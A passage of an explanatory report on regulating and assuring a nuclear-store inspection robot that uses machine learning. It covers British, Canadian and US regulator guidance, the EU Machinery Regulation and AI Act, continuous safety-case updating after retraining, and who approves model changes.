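### What nuclear regulators ask for

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, who must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Meeting a numerical bound may therefore not be enough. If a cheap interlock would reduce the store robot's contact rate well below one in 10,000, the operator needs a good reason not to fit it.

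The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC classify AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. The most demanding group contains systems whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose outputs people cannot check in time. The regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI and having conventional systems limit its inputs and outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, trust can be based on the design of the whole system instead of on the AI.

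They also give two examples that show why the setting matters. In the first, a robot handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box. The risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares human workers. In the second, an AI system with no apparent safety role recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. If the turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, so does the reactor, which puts needless demands on its protection system. A planner that keeps triggering the store robot's stop function creates the same problem.

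The regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval in one country does not bind the others.

ONR's more recent project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and brought regulators and nuclear operators together to discuss using image recognition to read radiographs of welds and to sort and characterise nuclear waste. ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether they can meet the safety requirements will depend on their detailed design. The project covered only networks that perform a single task and stop learning before use. The results are encouraging for the store robot's image-recognition network but provide little evidence about its navigation. ONR stresses that the report is not a formal regulatory position.

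Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for judging whether a system is suitable. It proposes grading AI systems by how much a failure would affect safety and how easily monitors or people could detect it. A failure with a minor effect on safety counts as low risk if it is detectable and medium risk if it is not.

The workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues reported in January 2025 took place in September 2024 and dealt specifically with inspection robots. The group that discussed a nuclear robot wanted its safety case to do three things:

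- limit its safety claims to the parts of the system that are autonomous;
- specify how the robot handles failures without a person's help;
- consider hardware measures that compensate for software errors.

The group also warned that localisation errors could make a robot miss inspections. The store robot's case does not cover this, because its top claim concerns only contact. A robot that photographs the wrong rack could still satisfy that claim, so the operator needs a second case, or a second top claim, about the quality of the inspections.

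Across all sectors, participants expected a safety case to state its assumptions openly and to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation. They wanted evidence that operators can intervene, and trials in restricted areas before wider use.

### International standards and European law

IEEE 7009-2024 is a voluntary standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It is relevant to any robot that cannot simply stop, such as a drone near a power line, because the robot's designer has to define and justify a different safe state.

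From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers that sell robots in the EU to have an outside body assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer whose network stops learning before delivery will have to establish whether that wording covers the network.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain other EU laws. In the Act's original text, the duties for such products start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the current text for the date and for how the Act treats machinery.

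### Updating the case after a change

A safety case describes the robot and its surroundings at the time of writing. The continuous assurance framework by Abeywickrama and colleagues aims to keep the case current by linking each claim to its evidence and, where possible, to a monitor. The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects a broken assumption or if confidence in the claim falls below a set threshold, such as 0.95. After a software update, an impact analysis sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide which evidence to renew first, based on its cost and importance to safety.

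Suppose the operator retrains a network in the store robot's planner. An impact analysis might give these results:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short readings lead to a stop command | Valid | The stop program has not changed |
| Rate of near approaches | Invalid | The trial record describes the old planner |
| Scanner error | Uncertain | The new planner may approach containers from other angles |
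| Braking | Valid if something outside the planner limits the speed | The tests assumed at most 0.5 m/s |
| Overall contact rate | Invalid until recalculated | It uses the old rate of near approaches |

Recalculating the contact rate takes seconds, but repeating 200 supervised patrols at one a day takes more than six months. An operator who wants to retrain more often than that could run several patrols a day or justify simulating some of them.

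Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase of their framework. Their software automatically updates the argument for their patrol robot when the probabilistic model checker's results change, but engineers have to link the other model checker's results by hand. Yan and colleagues' method can update a safety case fully automatically unless the requirements change.

Automatic updates save work but also repeat mistakes. A tool that reran the patrol robot's mistaken formula about Caution mode after every update would attach the same misleading result to the safety case each time. Bloomfield warns that automation can produce coherent documents that nobody really understands. He proposes that the people responsible for a decision write down what they understand about the system, its evidence and its risks, so that others can challenge their understanding. A reviewer who had to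 explain the patrol robot's formula in their own words might well have noticed the error.

A robot might one day check whether its own safety evidence still holds. Leahy and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system should detect when learning or a new environment has weakened its original verification, and warn its users. More ambitiously, it could run new simulations or tests to update that verification. They note that someone would then have to verify the part of the robot that does this.

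### Who approves a retrained model

At a British nuclear site, the operator remains legally accountable even if a supplier trains and tests the model. ONR therefore expects operators to have enough expertise to judge AI products and understand how they can fail. A supplier may regard its training data or test results as trade secrets, so the store's operator should secure a contractual right to see them, and to receive advance notice of every update, before buying the robot.

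ONR recommends assessing whether a change affects the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on the model, and then matching the new checks to that effect. It does not expect complete revalidation after every change. Unplanned changes need the same assessment, since a shift in the data can invalidate earlier claims even if the software stays the same. If a change needs regulatory permission, a separate ONR team assesses it, independently of the staff who took part in the project.

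EU law places some of this responsibility on whoever makes the change. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine in a way that affects its safety takes on the manufacturer's duties, and the modification can be purely digital. An operator who retrains a robot's safety network could therefore legally become the robot's manufacturer. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A manufacturer who expects such changes should define the permitted changes and the tests for them before the robot goes on sale.
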